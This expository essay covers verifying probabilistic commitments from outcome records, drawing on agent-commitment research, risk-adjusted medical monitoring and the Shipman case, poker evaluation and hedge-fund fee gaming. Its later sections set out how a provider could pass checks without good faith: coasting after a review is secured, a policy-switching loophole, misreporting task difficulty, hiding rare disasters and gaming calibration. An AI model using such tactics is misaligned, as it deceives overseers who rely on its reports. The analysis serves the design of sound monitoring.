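By definition, whether a policy is in good faith depends only on the probability that it brings about the promised condition. So if the operator observes whether that condition holds, two policies with the same outcome probabilities are either both in good faith or both shirking. She doesn't have to identify which policy a provider follows, so she needs less than the rank condition requires. Both providers in the table failed one time in twenty, the rate the operator had planned for.

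But a recipient may care about things that the promise left out. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Modeling Probabilistic Commitments for Maintenance Is Inherently Harder than for Achievement*, point out that a probabilistic commitment fixes the probability at only one time, so the recipient can only guess what will happen before then. In their example, the recipient wants a door open and the provider wants to close it to clean behind it. The provider could clean elsewhere first, but that might create a draft that blows the door shut. If the recipient needs to walk through halfway to the deadline, a policy under which the door tends to close early is worse for her than one under which it tends to close late, even if the door is equally likely to be open at the deadline under both.

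Two policies that give the same results today may give different results when circumstances change. If urgent jobs became twice as common, the provider that sets tasks aside for them would drop from 95 to 91 percent, while the one that runs its tool on every task would stay at 95. The operator can't foresee this from the record, because it covers only the period when the two providers' results were the same.

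A simulation by Zhang and colleagues shows how little a recipient can learn from a promise that requires no sacrifice from the provider. The provider can close a door to stop a wind that makes it hard for the recipient to move. Three sets of rewards are equally likely, and the provider doesn't know at first which one applies. Only one would make the trip to the door worthwhile for the provider itself. When the provider pursued only its own reward, it closed the door with probability 1/3. A selfish provider could therefore promise a probability of 1/3 and keep its word without losing any reward. If it promised 0.7 and kept its word, its expected reward would fall from 9.17 to 8.62, while the recipient's would rise from 4.33 to 7.79. The recipient could not learn from any number of kept promises of 1/3 whether the provider would accept that loss.

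### When the task may be harder than expected

The operator has more trouble when she does not know what success rate good faith would produce. Suppose she finds that a provider that promised 0.95 has a true rate of 0.80. The provider may have shirked, or the tasks may have been harder than either side believed. The figures for harder tasks here are illustrative:

| | Tasks as hard as both sides believed | Harder tasks |
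|---|---|---|
| Provider runs the thorough tool | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Provider spends part of the time on other work | 0.80 | 0.65 |

Durfee and Singh noticed in 2016 that uncertainty about what actions do is "qualitatively different" from uncertainty about rewards. An agent that learns something new about its rewards can always keep its original policy, because the news changes how much it likes the various outcomes but not its chance of reaching them. An agent that learns its actions work differently from what it believed may find that the policy it chose in good faith is unlikely to succeed and that another would do better. One could argue that a faithful agent must then switch to a policy that it was not allowed to choose at the start. Durfee and Singh warned that a commitment would mean nothing if agents had unlimited freedom to do this, and they left the question open.

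The rate of 0.80 could be due to inability, honest error or unwillingness. *Inability* means that no policy open to the provider would have reached 0.95. *Honest error* means that the provider chose a policy it had good reason to think would reach 0.95, but was wrong. *Unwillingness*, or shirking, means that the provider knew of a policy that would reach 0.95 and preferred another. These explanations can overlap, since a provider may honestly not realise that it is unable to reach 0.95. In a 2016 paper with Zhang, Chen and Witwicki, Durfee and Singh similarly distinguish non-volitional reasons for abandoning a commitment, such as actions that do not have the intended effect, from a change in what the agent wants.

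The reason for the failures makes little difference to planning. If nothing is going to change, the operator should expect one failure in five and prepare a backup. But the reason matters if she wants to improve the rate. Stronger incentives could help with an unwilling provider, but not with one that is already doing its best, which should promise less. A mistaken provider needs better information.

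Recording outcomes in more detail may not let the operator separate the explanations, as an example in *Repeated Games Where the Payoffs and Monitoring Structure Are Unknown* shows. Two partners each choose high or low effort on a project whose result may be high, medium or low. They do not know how productive the second partner's effort is. In the bad state of the world, that partner's effort raises the chances of a high and a medium result by only a fraction β as much as in the good state. If the second partner always works hard in the bad state, the results therefore have exactly the same probabilities as if that partner worked hard a fraction β of the time in the good state. Fudenberg and Yamamoto call such states "entangled". Three possible results would be enough to sustain cooperation if the partners knew the state, but when they don't, some of the gains from cooperation can be unattainable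 in the class of equilibria that the paper studies, however patient the partners are.

In the operator's case, suppose that running the thorough tool raises the success rate from 0.80 to 0.95 on ordinary tasks, but only from 0.80 to 0.85 on hard ones. She observes a rate of 0.85. The tasks may all have been hard, with the provider running the tool on every one, or they may all have been ordinary, with the provider running it on only a third. More detailed outcomes would help only if difficulty and neglect affected them differently, for instance if hard tasks led to late analyses and neglected ones to no analysis at all.

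### Whose uncertainty the promise covers

A provider that misjudged its task may still have kept its promise, depending on how the promise treats uncertainty about the environment. The 2020 definition averages over the environments the provider might be in. Suppose the provider in the table above thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the tasks are ordinary and a 10 percent chance that they are hard. If it runs the thorough tool, it succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.935, so it can promise 0.935 in good faith. If the tasks turn out to be hard, it will succeed only 80 percent of the time but will still have kept its promise.

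In a test problem that Zhang and colleagues call Food-or-Fire, an agent promises to reach the exit of a small maze by a deadline with probability at least 0.5. The maze is equally likely to be empty, to contain food that the agent wants, or to contain a fire. The agent's best policy is to find out which maze it is in, stay if there is food, and leave otherwise. It reaches the exit in two cases out of three, which is more than it promised. In the maze with food, it chooses never to leave, although nothing prevents it from leaving. Someone who watched a thousand runs in that maze would therefore count a thousand failures, even though the agent was acting in good faith.

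*Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Singh and Durfee, 2017) uses a stricter definition. The provider must reach the promised probability in every environment it considers possible, not just on average. Under this definition, the Food-or-Fire agent would break a promise of 0.5, and the provider with the thorough tool could promise no more than 0.80. The stricter promise is easier to check, because a true rate below the promised one proves that the provider broke its word, as long as the real environment was among those it had considered. But providers must promise less, so recipients will prepare backups they usually would not have needed.

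The averaged definition also assumes a known prior. If only the provider knows how likely it thought hard tasks were, it can excuse a poor record by saying it expected easy ones. This excuse becomes less credible as results accumulate, if the provider can see them and the tasks do not change. A provider that still promises 0.95 after several hundred analyses at a rate of 0.80 is no longer making an honest error. It is either unable or unwilling to do better, and in both cases it should stop making that promise. The operator can conclude this from the record alone, even though she can't tell whether the provider is unable or unwilling.

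### A good average and a broken promise

Now suppose the tasks are ordinary and the provider's true success rate is exactly 0.95, as promised. The provider succeeds at a rate of 0.99 when it works properly, but it does so on only about 79 percent of the tasks. It shirks on the other 21 percent, where its success rate is 0.80. Its overall rate is 0.79 × 0.99 + 0.21 × 0.80 = 0.95.

Whether the provider has kept its promises depends on when it decides which analyses to neglect. A commitment covers one condition and one deadline, so each analysis comes with its own promise. If the provider already knows when it makes a promise that it will shirk on that analysis, the probability of success is 0.80 and it breaks that promise, even if it does better than it promised on other analyses. In that case it has broken about one promise in five. If it instead makes each promise first and then decides at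 random whether to shirk, with a 21 percent chance of shirking, each analysis had a 0.95 probability of success when it was promised, and the provider has kept every promise.

If the neglected tasks are scattered at random, these two providers' records have exactly the same probabilities, and no amount of data can distinguish them. The definition allows a provider to draw lots, and sometimes that is its best choice. In their paper with Zhang, Chen and Witwicki, Durfee and Singh describe an agent that can move to either of two places and is certain to arrive. It has promised to go to one of them with probability at least 0.5 but would get a higher reward at the other. Its best policy is to go to each with probability 0.5. Half the time it knowingly disappoints the other party when it could easily have done otherwise, but it is still acting in good faith.

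The parties could avoid the difficulty by agreeing that the 0.95 applies to the average over a long series of tasks. The provider would then have kept its promise however it chose which tasks to neglect. But this would serve many recipients poorly. If an operator urgently needs one analysis in five, a high average is little help to her when those are the ones the provider neglects. She could detect this by calculating a separate success rate for her urgent tasks, which would be close to 0.80. She can do the same with any feature of the tasks that she can see, such as the day of the week, but not when the provider chooses by something hidden from her, such as how much other work it has that day.

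### Changing policy after the promise

A provider often learns something useful between the promise and the deadline, and may then want to change its policy. Requiring every new policy to reach ρ from the provider's current state would be too strict, because the robot at the gate could not comply after two failed tries.

Durfee and Singh and their co-authors therefore proposed a rule in 2016 for when a provider may switch to another policy. The new policy must agree with every choice the provider has made so far, and its probability of reaching the promised condition, calculated from the initial state, must be at least ρ. Among the policies that qualify, the provider takes the one with the highest value from its current state. The requirement to agree with past choices addresses a danger that Durfee and Singh describe in *On the Trustworthy Fulfillment of Commitments*. If a provider joins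 the first half of one acceptable policy to the second half of another, the result may not be acceptable.

In a footnote to the 2020 article, Zhang and colleagues report corner cases in which a dishonest provider could exploit the rule to increase its own reward. The footnote gives no example, but one is easy to construct.

A provider promises in the morning to deliver a report by evening with probability at least 0.5. At noon it will learn whether it will spend the afternoon at the north or south office, each equally likely. It can finish the report for certain at either office, but it would rather do other work. It has no decisions to make before noon.

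| Policy | At the north office | At the south office | Probability of delivery, judged from the morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver only in the north | Report | Other work | 0.5 |
| Deliver only in the south | Other work | Report | 0.5 |
| What the provider actually does | Other work | Other work | 0 |

The provider starts the day with the policy of delivering only in the north. If it ends up in the south, it keeps this policy and does other work. If it ends up in the north, it switches to delivering only in the south, so it does other work there too. The 2016 rule permits the switch because the new policy also has a 0.5 probability of delivery, as calculated from the morning, and agrees with everything the provider has done so far. The provider therefore never delivers a report, but at either office it can truthfully say that its current policy meets the promise, since it would have delivered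 at the other one.

The 2016 paper sketched a proof that the rule protects the commitment. The argument was that every policy the provider could end up with succeeds with probability at least ρ, so the provider's overall behaviour must too. This would follow if the provider chose its final policy without knowing how events had turned out. But in the example, the provider chooses after it knows which office it is in, and picks the policy that calls for no report there.

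Zhang and colleagues closed the loophole by tying the requirement to the history that the provider has actually reached. When it reconsiders at time t, its new policy must succeed with probability at least

ρₜ = Pr(S_T ∈ Φ | history up to t, old policy).

This is the chance of success that its old policy would have had from that point on. Zhang and colleagues had already used the same device in 2017 for their stricter definition. In the example, a provider that starts with the policy of delivering only in the north has a requirement of 1 in the north, so it must write the report there. In the south the requirement is 0, so the provider can do as it likes. Its overall probability of delivery is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, as promised. A provider that follows this rule never lowers its chance of success on any branch, so its overall chance cannot fall below ρ. It can still change its policy to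 increase its own reward, as long as it does not lower that chance. The robot with one try left can also comply, because the requirement at that point is 0.7.

The operator cannot see which policy the provider started with, so after a single evening without a report she cannot tell whether it followed the repaired rule or used the loophole. If the provider was in the north, it can say that it had planned from the start to deliver only in the south, and nobody can rerun the day to check. A single failure is also weak evidence. A provider that keeps a promise of 0.5 fails half the time and one that uses the loophole fails every time, so the likelihood ratio is only 2.

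Over many promises the fraud becomes obvious, because the provider's success rate is 0 instead of 0.5. The chance that a good-faith provider would miss ten reports in a row is 1 in 1,024. An operator who knows where the provider spent each afternoon may become suspicious sooner, after one failure in the north and another in the south. But this isn't proof, because the provider can say it picked a different office for each promise.

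A provider that used the loophole on only one promise in ten would deliver 45 percent of its reports. The operator would need about 850 promises to detect this, by the normal approximation and with the error limits used earlier for the running example. A patient who has only one operation has no other outcome to compare with the surgeon's account of it.

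## Adjusting the record for luck that can be observed

The tests described so far treat luck as unobservable, but a recipient can often observe part of it. She may know that the network failed, that a patient was already very ill, or that other providers failed on the same day. This information lets her learn more from each outcome, so she needs fewer outcomes to reach a judgement.

### Which observations are worth using

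Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asked when information beyond the final result can improve a contract with someone whose actions nobody else sees. In one of his examples, a repairman's effort affects how long a machine runs before it breaks down, but the machine may also break down because of a component he cannot influence. If the owner can find out which component failed, both can do better under a contract that pays the repairman more when the fault was outside his control.

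Holmström proved that an extra signal is worth using exactly when it carries information about the hidden action that the result alone does not. Economists call this the *informativeness principle*. In Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb's version, a signal has value if and only if it affects the likelihood ratio. Some details of an outcome fail this test. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives the example of a householder whose precautions make a break-in less likely but do not affect the damage. Once the insurer knows a break-in has happened, it learns nothing more about the precautions from the size of the loss.

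The principle is about contracts, but statisticians use the same condition to decide whether an observation adds anything to an inference, so it applies to the operator's test too. Suppose that she can see whether each task was easy or hard, and that the provider has no influence over which it gets. Let h be the share of tasks that are hard. On a hard task, a good-faith provider fails with probability g and a shirking one with probability s. The probability that a task is hard and ends in failure is h × g under good faith and h × s under shirking, so the likelihood ratio of that observation is

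(h × s) / (h × g) = s/g.

The share of hard tasks cancels out, which leaves the ratio of the two failure rates on hard tasks. The same reasoning gives a ratio for failures on easy tasks, and two more for successes. Knowing the difficulty is useless only if the ratios for hard tasks equal those for easy ones. Call the shared ratio a for failures and b for successes. A shirking provider must either fail or succeed, so its two probabilities add up to 1:

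a × g + b × (1 − g) = 1.

If g differs between hard and easy tasks, this equation can hold for both only when a and b are 1, which means that shirking never affects the outcome. So if shirking ever affects the outcome, and difficulty changes a good-faith provider's chances, the operator should take difficulty into account.

Here are some illustrative figures, which average out to the rates in the running example:

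| | Easy tasks (80% of the total) | Hard tasks (20% of the total) | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good-faith provider fails | 1% | 21% | 5% |
| Shirking provider fails | 16% | 36% | 20% |
| Likelihood ratio of a failure | 16 | 1.7 | 4 |
| Likelihood ratio of a success | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

If the operator initially thinks that one provider in ten shirks, a failure on an easy task raises her estimate of the probability of shirking to 64 percent, while a failure on a hard task raises it to only 16 percent. If she didn't know the task's difficulty, her estimate would be 31 percent in both cases.

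She can also use the new ratios in the betting test. The bets are still fair against a provider that succeeds at the good-faith rates, so the limit of 1 in 20 on false accusations still holds. Her stake grows faster against a shirking provider, and by the same rough formula, she can accuse it after about 12 tasks instead of 21. The adjustment also protects a good-faith provider that happens to get mostly hard tasks. If all of its tasks were hard, it would fail 21 percent of the time, and an operator who ignored the difficulty would almost certainly accuse it eventually.

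Holmström showed that any informative signal, however noisy, has some value if it costs nothing to collect. The result does not establish how much value, so a recipient still has to decide whether the difficulty of each task is worth recording.

### Risk-adjusted monitoring in medicine

Patients vary too much to be divided only into easy and hard cases, so statisticians who monitor doctors estimate a separate probability of death, p, for each patient from what was known before treatment, such as age and diagnosis. *Debate*, a paper on methods for monitoring surgeons, sets out the usual way to score the results. Suppose a hospital wants to detect a doubling of the odds of death. Doubling the odds changes the probability of death from p to 2p/(1 + p), which makes a death 2/(1 + p) times as probable and a survival 1/(1 + p) times as probable. The running likelihood ratio therefore almost doubles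 when a patient with a 2 percent risk dies, but rises by only a third when a patient with a 50 percent risk dies. It falls by a third if the high-risk patient survives and hardly changes if the low-risk patient does.

The hospital plots the logarithm of the running ratio on a chart and investigates if the line reaches a limit. *Severe head injury in children*, a study of intensive care in England and Wales, used a limit of 2.9 for error rates of 5 percent and 4.6 for error rates of 1 percent. These are the logarithms of the limits in Wald's sequential test. The study also reset the line to zero whenever it would have dropped below. Otherwise years of good results could take a surgeon's line so far below zero that many patients could die before it reached the limit. A chart with this reset is called a CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Even a good surgeon's line will eventually reach the limit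 by chance, so users choose the limit based on the average time before a false alarm.

Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues applied the sequential version to past records in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (2003). For babies under a year old who had heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary between 1984 and 1995, the test could have raised an alarm after the 1991 edition of a national surgical register came out. For older patients of Harold Shipman, an English general practitioner who murdered at least 215 people, it could have raised an alarm in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and whom he was compared with. Police arrested him in 1998. The results of a team of heart surgeons in London showed no significant deviation from what was expected.

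Spiegelhalter and Best (2004), in *Shipman's statistical legacy*, note that the 1985 alarm was possible only in theory, because nobody had data on the death rates of individual general practitioners. They also describe a pilot study at Imperial College London that charted deaths among the patients of 1,009 general practitioners from 1993 to 1999. Twelve of the doctors, including Shipman, crossed the alarm limit. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates. At the pilot's alarm rate, monitoring all 27,000 general practitioners in England and Wales would have produced about 320 alarms. *Following Shipman* reports that 33 of the 1,009 doctors crossed a more sensitive limit.

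Almost no doctors are murderers, so even with a false alarm rate of about 1 percent, nearly all the alarms were false. Written evidence to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a British public inquiry into the deaths of babies at a hospital in Chester, makes the same point about Shipman. The chart would have identified him as an outlier about 18 months before anyone raised concerns, but only an investigation could have shown that his patients' deaths had no innocent explanation.

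Risk-adjusted tests have also done reasonably well on less extreme cases. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* applied one to 23,020 heart bypass admissions in Massachusetts, covering 83 hospital-years. The test raised six alerts at three hospitals, while the state's public reports identified five cases of high mortality at two hospitals.

### A monitoring system without risk adjustment

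NHS England announced in December 2025 that it was introducing a CUSUM system in all maternity services in England (*NHS maternity signal system will spot and stop emerging safety concerns*). The system counts stillbirths and early deaths among babies born at term, and tests whether a unit's rate has reached double the national rate. A unit that crosses a limit must complete a safety check within eight working days.

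NHS England's *Annex 4*, which explains the statistics, sets the limit for an amber signal so that a false alarm takes 20 periods to appear on average. If the periods are months, like the expected counts, a unit whose true rate matches the national one will reach the limit after about 20 months on average. According to the NHS England guidance, an amber signal means there is a 95 percent chance that the increase is real, but that chance depends on how many units have become less safe, just as the share of the operator's accusations that are correct depends on how many providers shirk.

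The system does not adjust for the condition of individual babies or for the ethnicity and deprivation of the population. NHS England's *Annex 5* accepts that some specialist hospitals may trigger more signals because they care for more babies with serious congenital conditions. But it warns that adjusting for demographic factors could hide real safety problems. If women in poor areas received worse care, for example, an adjustment for deprivation would treat some of the resulting deaths as normal. NHS England tries to limit the role of luck by counting only term births, where poor care is more likely to be the cause of a death than in premature births. It can tolerate false alarms because a signal only leads to a check.

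### Missing and misreported risk factors

In the Shipman study, the Imperial team adjusted for patients' ages but not for whether they lived in care homes, which is also a risk factor, and death rates still varied more than thirtyfold between doctors. The team widened its allowance for chance to cover unmeasured differences between patients. This reduces false alarms but also makes a dangerous doctor harder to detect.

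*Case-mix and the use of control charts in monitoring mortality rates* shows how much adjustment can matter. It compared charts of raw and adjusted death rates after bypass surgery at 27 New York hospitals over ten years. The raw charts gave 14 warnings and the adjusted charts gave 16, but only about ten warnings appeared on both.

Risk estimates can also be wrong overall. *Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate*, a study of adult heart surgery, used published weights for established risk factors. If a hospital borrowed weights that overstated its patients' risk by a third, a surgeon whose patients died a third more often than their true risk predicted would still appear to meet expectations.

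An adjustment is most vulnerable when the provider supplies the information it uses. The surgical register in the Bristol analysis was voluntary and used data from the surgeons, according to a review of the evidence for the Bristol Inquiry. Suppose the operator's provider is shirking and reports every task as hard. It fails on 20 percent of them, and the operator expects a good-faith provider to fail on 21 percent of hard tasks, so the adjusted test will almost never flag it. She can catch the misreporting only if she knows that about one task in five should be hard and notices that the provider never reports an easy one.

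A condition that is visible and accurately reported can still mislead if the provider's own conduct helps cause it. Suppose tasks are hard when the network is busy, and a provider who starts late is more likely to run into a busy network. If shirking raises the share of hard tasks from 20 to 40 percent, that share no longer cancels out of the likelihood ratio. The ratio for a failure on a hard task is then (0.40 × 0.36)/(0.20 × 0.21), or about 3.4. An operator who left out the shares and used 0.36/0.21, or about 1.7, would excuse the provider for a difficulty it had helped to create. She can avoid this by recording only conditions that were settled before the provider made any decisions.

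Providers may also choose which tasks to accept. Without adjustment, a provider that took only easy tasks could shirk on just over a quarter of them and still succeed 95 percent of the time. Adjustment removes this advantage, because the operator expects 99 percent success on easy tasks. But if the provider notices difficulties that the operator doesn't record, it can turn down the worst of the hard tasks and beat her benchmark without taking any more care.

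### Comparison with others facing the same conditions

An operator who can't see how difficult a task was may be able to infer it from other providers' results. This is *relative performance evaluation*, which Holmström analysed in 1982. Holmström explains in his lecture that other people's results are useful when they reveal something about the outside conditions that affected the person being judged. If each provider's luck is independent of everyone else's, the comparison adds no information.

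Suppose ten providers work for the operator, and each day their tasks are either all easy or all hard. She can't see which, but she believes that nine of the providers act in good faith. If the tenth fails on a day when none of the others do, the tasks were probably easy, and the likelihood ratio of the failure is about 10. If three of the others also fail, the tasks were almost certainly hard, and the ratio drops to 1.7. She learns nearly as much from the other providers' results as she would from seeing the difficulty herself.

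Holmström defends judging a provider partly by results it doesn't control, which may seem unfair. He argues that the provider's own result already depends on outside conditions, and that comparing it with the other results filters out some of those conditions.

The method worked well in the Shipman case. Spiegelhalter and Best describe a 2001 report in which Richard Baker compared the number of death certificates Shipman had signed with the number expected from other local doctors. Among patients aged 65 or over, Baker estimated 175 excess deaths of women and 49 of men by 1998. In 2002, the public inquiry confirmed almost exactly that many victims in this age group.

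The comparison is unreliable if the others are shirking too. On an easy day, there is a 43 percent chance that two or more of nine shirking providers will fail. If that happens, an operator who believes they are acting in good faith will be at least 96 percent sure that the day was hard, and she will excuse all ten. The maternity system has a similar weakness, because NHS England calculates the national rate from the same units that it monitors and updates the rate every year. If care slowly worsened everywhere, the expected number of deaths would rise too. A fixed promise such as 0.95 gives the recipient some protection, since she can also check whether the whole group is falling short of it.

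Comparison can also change how providers behave. Holmström warns that people who work together may cooperate less or collude if they are compared with one another. He also advises against removing all the effects of oil prices from oil executives' pay, because executives should consider those prices when deciding what to invest in. Similarly, if the operator excuses every failure on busy days, a provider that could have prepared for a busy network has less reason to do so.

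### Subtracting known chance events

In poker, much of the luck comes from the cards, whose probabilities everyone knows. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes a match in which the computer program Claudico lost to four professionals by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands. (A big blind is a compulsory bet that players use as a unit for results.) Professionals consider this margin huge, but after 80,000 hands over seven days, the result was on the edge of statistical significance.

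AIVAT, a method for evaluating players, corrects each result for the luck of the cards. For every card dealt, the evaluator estimates the average value of the player's position before and after it, then subtracts the change from the final result. Suppose that a player is equally likely to get a good card, which raises that value by 10 chips, or a bad one, which lowers it by 10. In one hand, the player gets a good card and wins 12 chips, and in the next, the player gets a bad card and loses 7. The corrected results are +2 and +3, which are much closer together than +12 and −7 but have the same average, 2.5.

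If the evaluator had wrongly estimated the cards at +6 and −6, the corrected results would have been +6 and −1, which vary more but still average 2.5. Whatever estimates she uses, the corrections cancel out over many hands, as long as the probabilities of the cards are right. Burch and colleagues stress that players therefore can't improve their expected score by adapting their play to the method.

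AIVAT also removes luck from the player's own choices. Good poker players make some decisions at random, and a bluff may come at a lucky moment. An evaluator who knows the player's strategy can treat these decisions like cards with known probabilities. She can also calculate what would have happened if the player had held different cards, because the opponent could not see them and would have acted the same way.

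Burch and colleagues report that AIVAT can reduce the number of hands needed to reach a conclusion by more than a factor of 10. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 68 percent over a million games that a poker program played against itself. Because the number of hands needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, that reduction cuts it to about a tenth. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) lists the evaluations of the poker programs DeepStack and Pluribus among AIVAT's landmark applications.

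A recipient who sees only outcomes can't use all of AIVAT, because she doesn't know the provider's strategy. If she did, she could calculate its probability of success and would not need a record. When no player's strategy is known, AIVAT is identical to an earlier method, MIVAT, which corrects only for chance events.

The operator can apply that part to her easy and hard tasks. A good-faith provider's chance of success is 0.95 before anyone knows the difficulty, 0.79 if the task is hard and 0.99 if it is easy. Counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, she adds 0.16 to the result of each hard task and subtracts 0.04 from the result of each easy one. By the formula for a fixed test, this lowers the number of tasks she needs only from 34 to 31, because she cannot observe most of the luck in her tasks.

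The likelihood ratios in the earlier table use the same information better, since they give far more weight to a failure on an easy task than to one on a hard task. But they depend on accurate failure rates. If hard tasks are harder than the operator believes, she will accuse good-faith providers too often. The subtracted corrections still average zero in that case, provided she knows how often hard tasks occur.

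## How a provider who knows the test can pass it without good faith

Poker players can't improve their expected AIVAT score by adapting their play to it, but most of the tests described so far lack this protection. Their error rates hold for a provider that follows one policy throughout. A provider that knows the rules of the test can improve its chances of passing, even if it can't influence which tasks it gets.

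### Coasting within a review

Suppose the operator reviews the provider's work in blocks of 100 tasks and passes it if at least 90 succeed. A provider that keeps its promise of a 0.95 success rate on every task passes 98.9 percent of the time, while one that shirks on every task, with a success rate of 0.80, passes 0.6 percent of the time. The test would work very well if these were the only two policies a provider could follow.

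But a provider with 90 successes after 95 tasks has already passed, so it can neglect the last five (*coasting*). A provider that works properly has at least 90 successes by the 95th task about two times in three. If it then stops working after its ninetieth success, it passes exactly as often as a provider that works properly to the end, because nothing it does after that success can change the result. It delivers 90 analyses instead of about 95, and the client can't rely on its promises for the remaining tasks.

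The review has this slack because it has to tolerate bad luck. A good-faith provider fails about five times in 100 tasks, and the operator allows ten failures so that she will rarely accuse an unlucky one. A provider that tracks its own record knows how many of those ten have already happened by chance, and it can use the rest on purpose. Longer reviews have proportionally less slack, because chance variation in the number of failures typically grows only with the square root of the number of tasks. A review of 1,000 tasks that allows 66 failures also passes a good-faith provider about 98.9 percent of the time, but it leaves 16 spare failures in 1,000 instead of 5 in 100, though the provider could still use all 16 together at the end.

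A review can also stop mattering to a provider that has done badly. If its eleventh failure comes on task 80, it can no longer pass, so the review gives it no reason to work on the last 20 tasks.

The betting test has no final task, but a good record similarly lets the provider get away with later failures. After 95 successes in 100 tasks, the operator's stake is so low that the provider could fail the next eight in a row without being accused. If the operator reset her stake to 1 whenever it fell below 1, as hospitals do with CUSUM charts, the provider could fail only two in a row without being accused, but the test would eventually produce false alarms, as those charts do.

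The operator can also look at when the failures happen. A good-faith provider would fail all of the last five tasks in about three of every ten million reviews, so the operator can detect a provider that stops working on them completely. A provider that merely shirks on those tasks fails one of the five on average, which she would notice only by comparing the last five tasks across many reviews.

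Hiding which tasks count works better. The operator could record 200 tasks and, once they are all finished, draw 100 of them at random for the review. The provider could then rarely be sure of the verdict before the last few tasks, so it could rarely ease off earlier without risking failure. But the slack would remain, and a provider that let its success rate slip to 0.93 on every task would still pass about 91 percent of these reviews.

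### Good records that hide a rare disaster

Some providers can get good results most of the time by accepting a small risk of a very large failure. For example, a firm that never backs up its clients' data looks cheaper and faster than its competitors until a disk fails and the clients lose their data.

If such a policy has a 10 percent chance of collapse each year, a provider who follows it has a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) of a clean record after five years. Five clean years are therefore weak evidence of good faith. A client who began by thinking that half of all providers ran this risk, and that the others never collapsed, would still think after those five years that there was a 37 percent chance their provider was running it. For a provider running the risk, the chance of a clean record falls below 5 percent only after 29 years.

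*The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) shows how a fund manager with no skill can use this kind of risk to imitate a skilled one. For example, a manager with $100 million in government bonds might want to report a return 10 percent better than that of the bonds. The manager sells options that pay the buyers a total of $110 million if some unlikely market event occurs, such as a sharp fall in share prices on a particular day. If the event has a probability of 1 in 11, a fair price for the options is $10 million, leaving interest aside. The fund now holds $110 million, just enough to pay the buyers. Ten times in eleven the event does not occur and the manager reports an excess return of 10 percent, but otherwise the fund loses everything. The investors gain nothing on average, because 10/11 × $110 million = $100 million.

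In general, a manager who wants to multiply a year's return by a factor x has to accept a chance of collapse of at most 1 − 1/x. The manager can therefore match any series of excess returns x₁, x₂, …, x_T, without knowing how anyone else earned them, with probability at least

1 / (x₁ × x₂ × … × x_T).

For 10 percent a year over ten years, this is 1/1.1¹⁰, or 38.6 percent. Hedge funds commonly charge 2 percent of the fund and 20 percent of the excess return. Foster and Young calculated that, at those rates, an unskilled manager who starts with $100 million can expect to earn over $40 million in ten years. A manager who really could beat the bonds by 10 percent every year would earn over $80 million.

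Managers who do this need not be dishonest. Some may believe they can outsmart the market and have simply been lucky so far, but Foster and Young point out that the result for investors is much the same. They also cite Agarwal and Naik's 2004 finding that the returns of many equity funds resemble those from selling options of this kind, though this does not prove the managers were doing it deliberately.

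The usual reforms don't solve the problem. Some contracts pay a bonus only when the fund passes its previous peak, but the imitator's fund reaches a new peak every year until it collapses. If the bonus is postponed for ten years, the imitator will probably never collect it. But if the fund survives, it will have grown to $352 million, so the expected bonus is still $43 million. Making managers invest their own money in the fund doesn't deter the imitator either, because the options are fairly priced, so the manager's stake loses nothing on average.

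Foster and Young proved that, in their model, any penalty large enough to keep out risk-neutral imitators also keeps out the skilled managers they imitate. This is because the manager would have to deposit the money for the penalty in advance. For example, a manager might deposit $11 million for one year and forfeit it if the fund collapses. The imitator loses the deposit one time in eleven, an expected cost of $1 million. A skilled manager never loses it, but gives up the extra 10 percent, or $1.1 million, that the money could have earned if invested. Because the imitator collects the fee only ten times in eleven, the fee must exceed $1.1 million to cover the expected loss, and the skilled manager needs the same amount.

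The version published in 2010, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers on their returns alone, and that investors need to know the managers' positions and strategies. The exact result depends on a market in which anyone can take on a rare risk for a fair price. Most providers have no such market, but a recipient still has difficulty telling neglect from good faith by results alone whenever neglect improves ordinary results and rarely causes a failure.

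### Probabilities that the provider announces itself

When tasks differ, the operator may prefer to let the provider state its own probability of success before each one. She can then check whether the provider is *calibrated*, meaning that about 90 percent of tasks succeed when it says 0.9, about 60 percent when it says 0.6, and so on. A provider can pass this test without knowing anything about its chances.

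Researchers usually discuss the problem in terms of a weather forecaster. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proved that a forecaster can be calibrated in the long run whatever the weather does, as long as the forecasts are partly random. A forecaster who follows a predictable rule can be wrong every time, for example if it rains whenever the forecast is below 50 percent and stays dry otherwise. According to *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022), several journals rejected the paper because they thought the result could not be true.

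Hart's own proof treats forecasting as a game against an imaginary rainmaker, who sets the chance of rain each day and may react to earlier forecasts. A forecaster who knew the rainmaker's strategy could work out the chance of rain each day and announce it, rounded to a value on a fixed list. Over enough days, the law of large numbers would make the frequency of rain at each forecast value closely match that value. So for every rainmaker strategy, the forecaster has a well-calibrated reply.

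If a player has a good reply to each of the opponent's strategies, von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that a single reply works against them all. This holds in any game with a finite number of strategies, provided the players may randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, someone who knows how often the opponent plays each move can always find a reply that at least breaks even on average. The theorem then implies that one way of playing breaks even against every opponent, which is to choose each move a third of the time. In the forecasting game, it implies that some randomised rule is well calibrated against every rainmaker, including one the forecaster knows nothing about.

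Hart showed that a forecaster with N possible forecasts needs at most N³ days to bring the expected gap between forecasts and frequencies down to 1/N. Reducing the gap to 10 percentage points therefore takes at most 1,000 days. Hart's proof doesn't construct the forecasting rule, but other researchers have found explicit ones.

A provider that used such a rule could neglect its tasks as it pleased and still be calibrated, as long as its conduct on a task did not depend on the number it had just drawn. Its numbers would match its results in the long run even if it broke promises. A provider that completes every odd-numbered task, ignores every even-numbered one, and always announces 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but breaks half of its promises.

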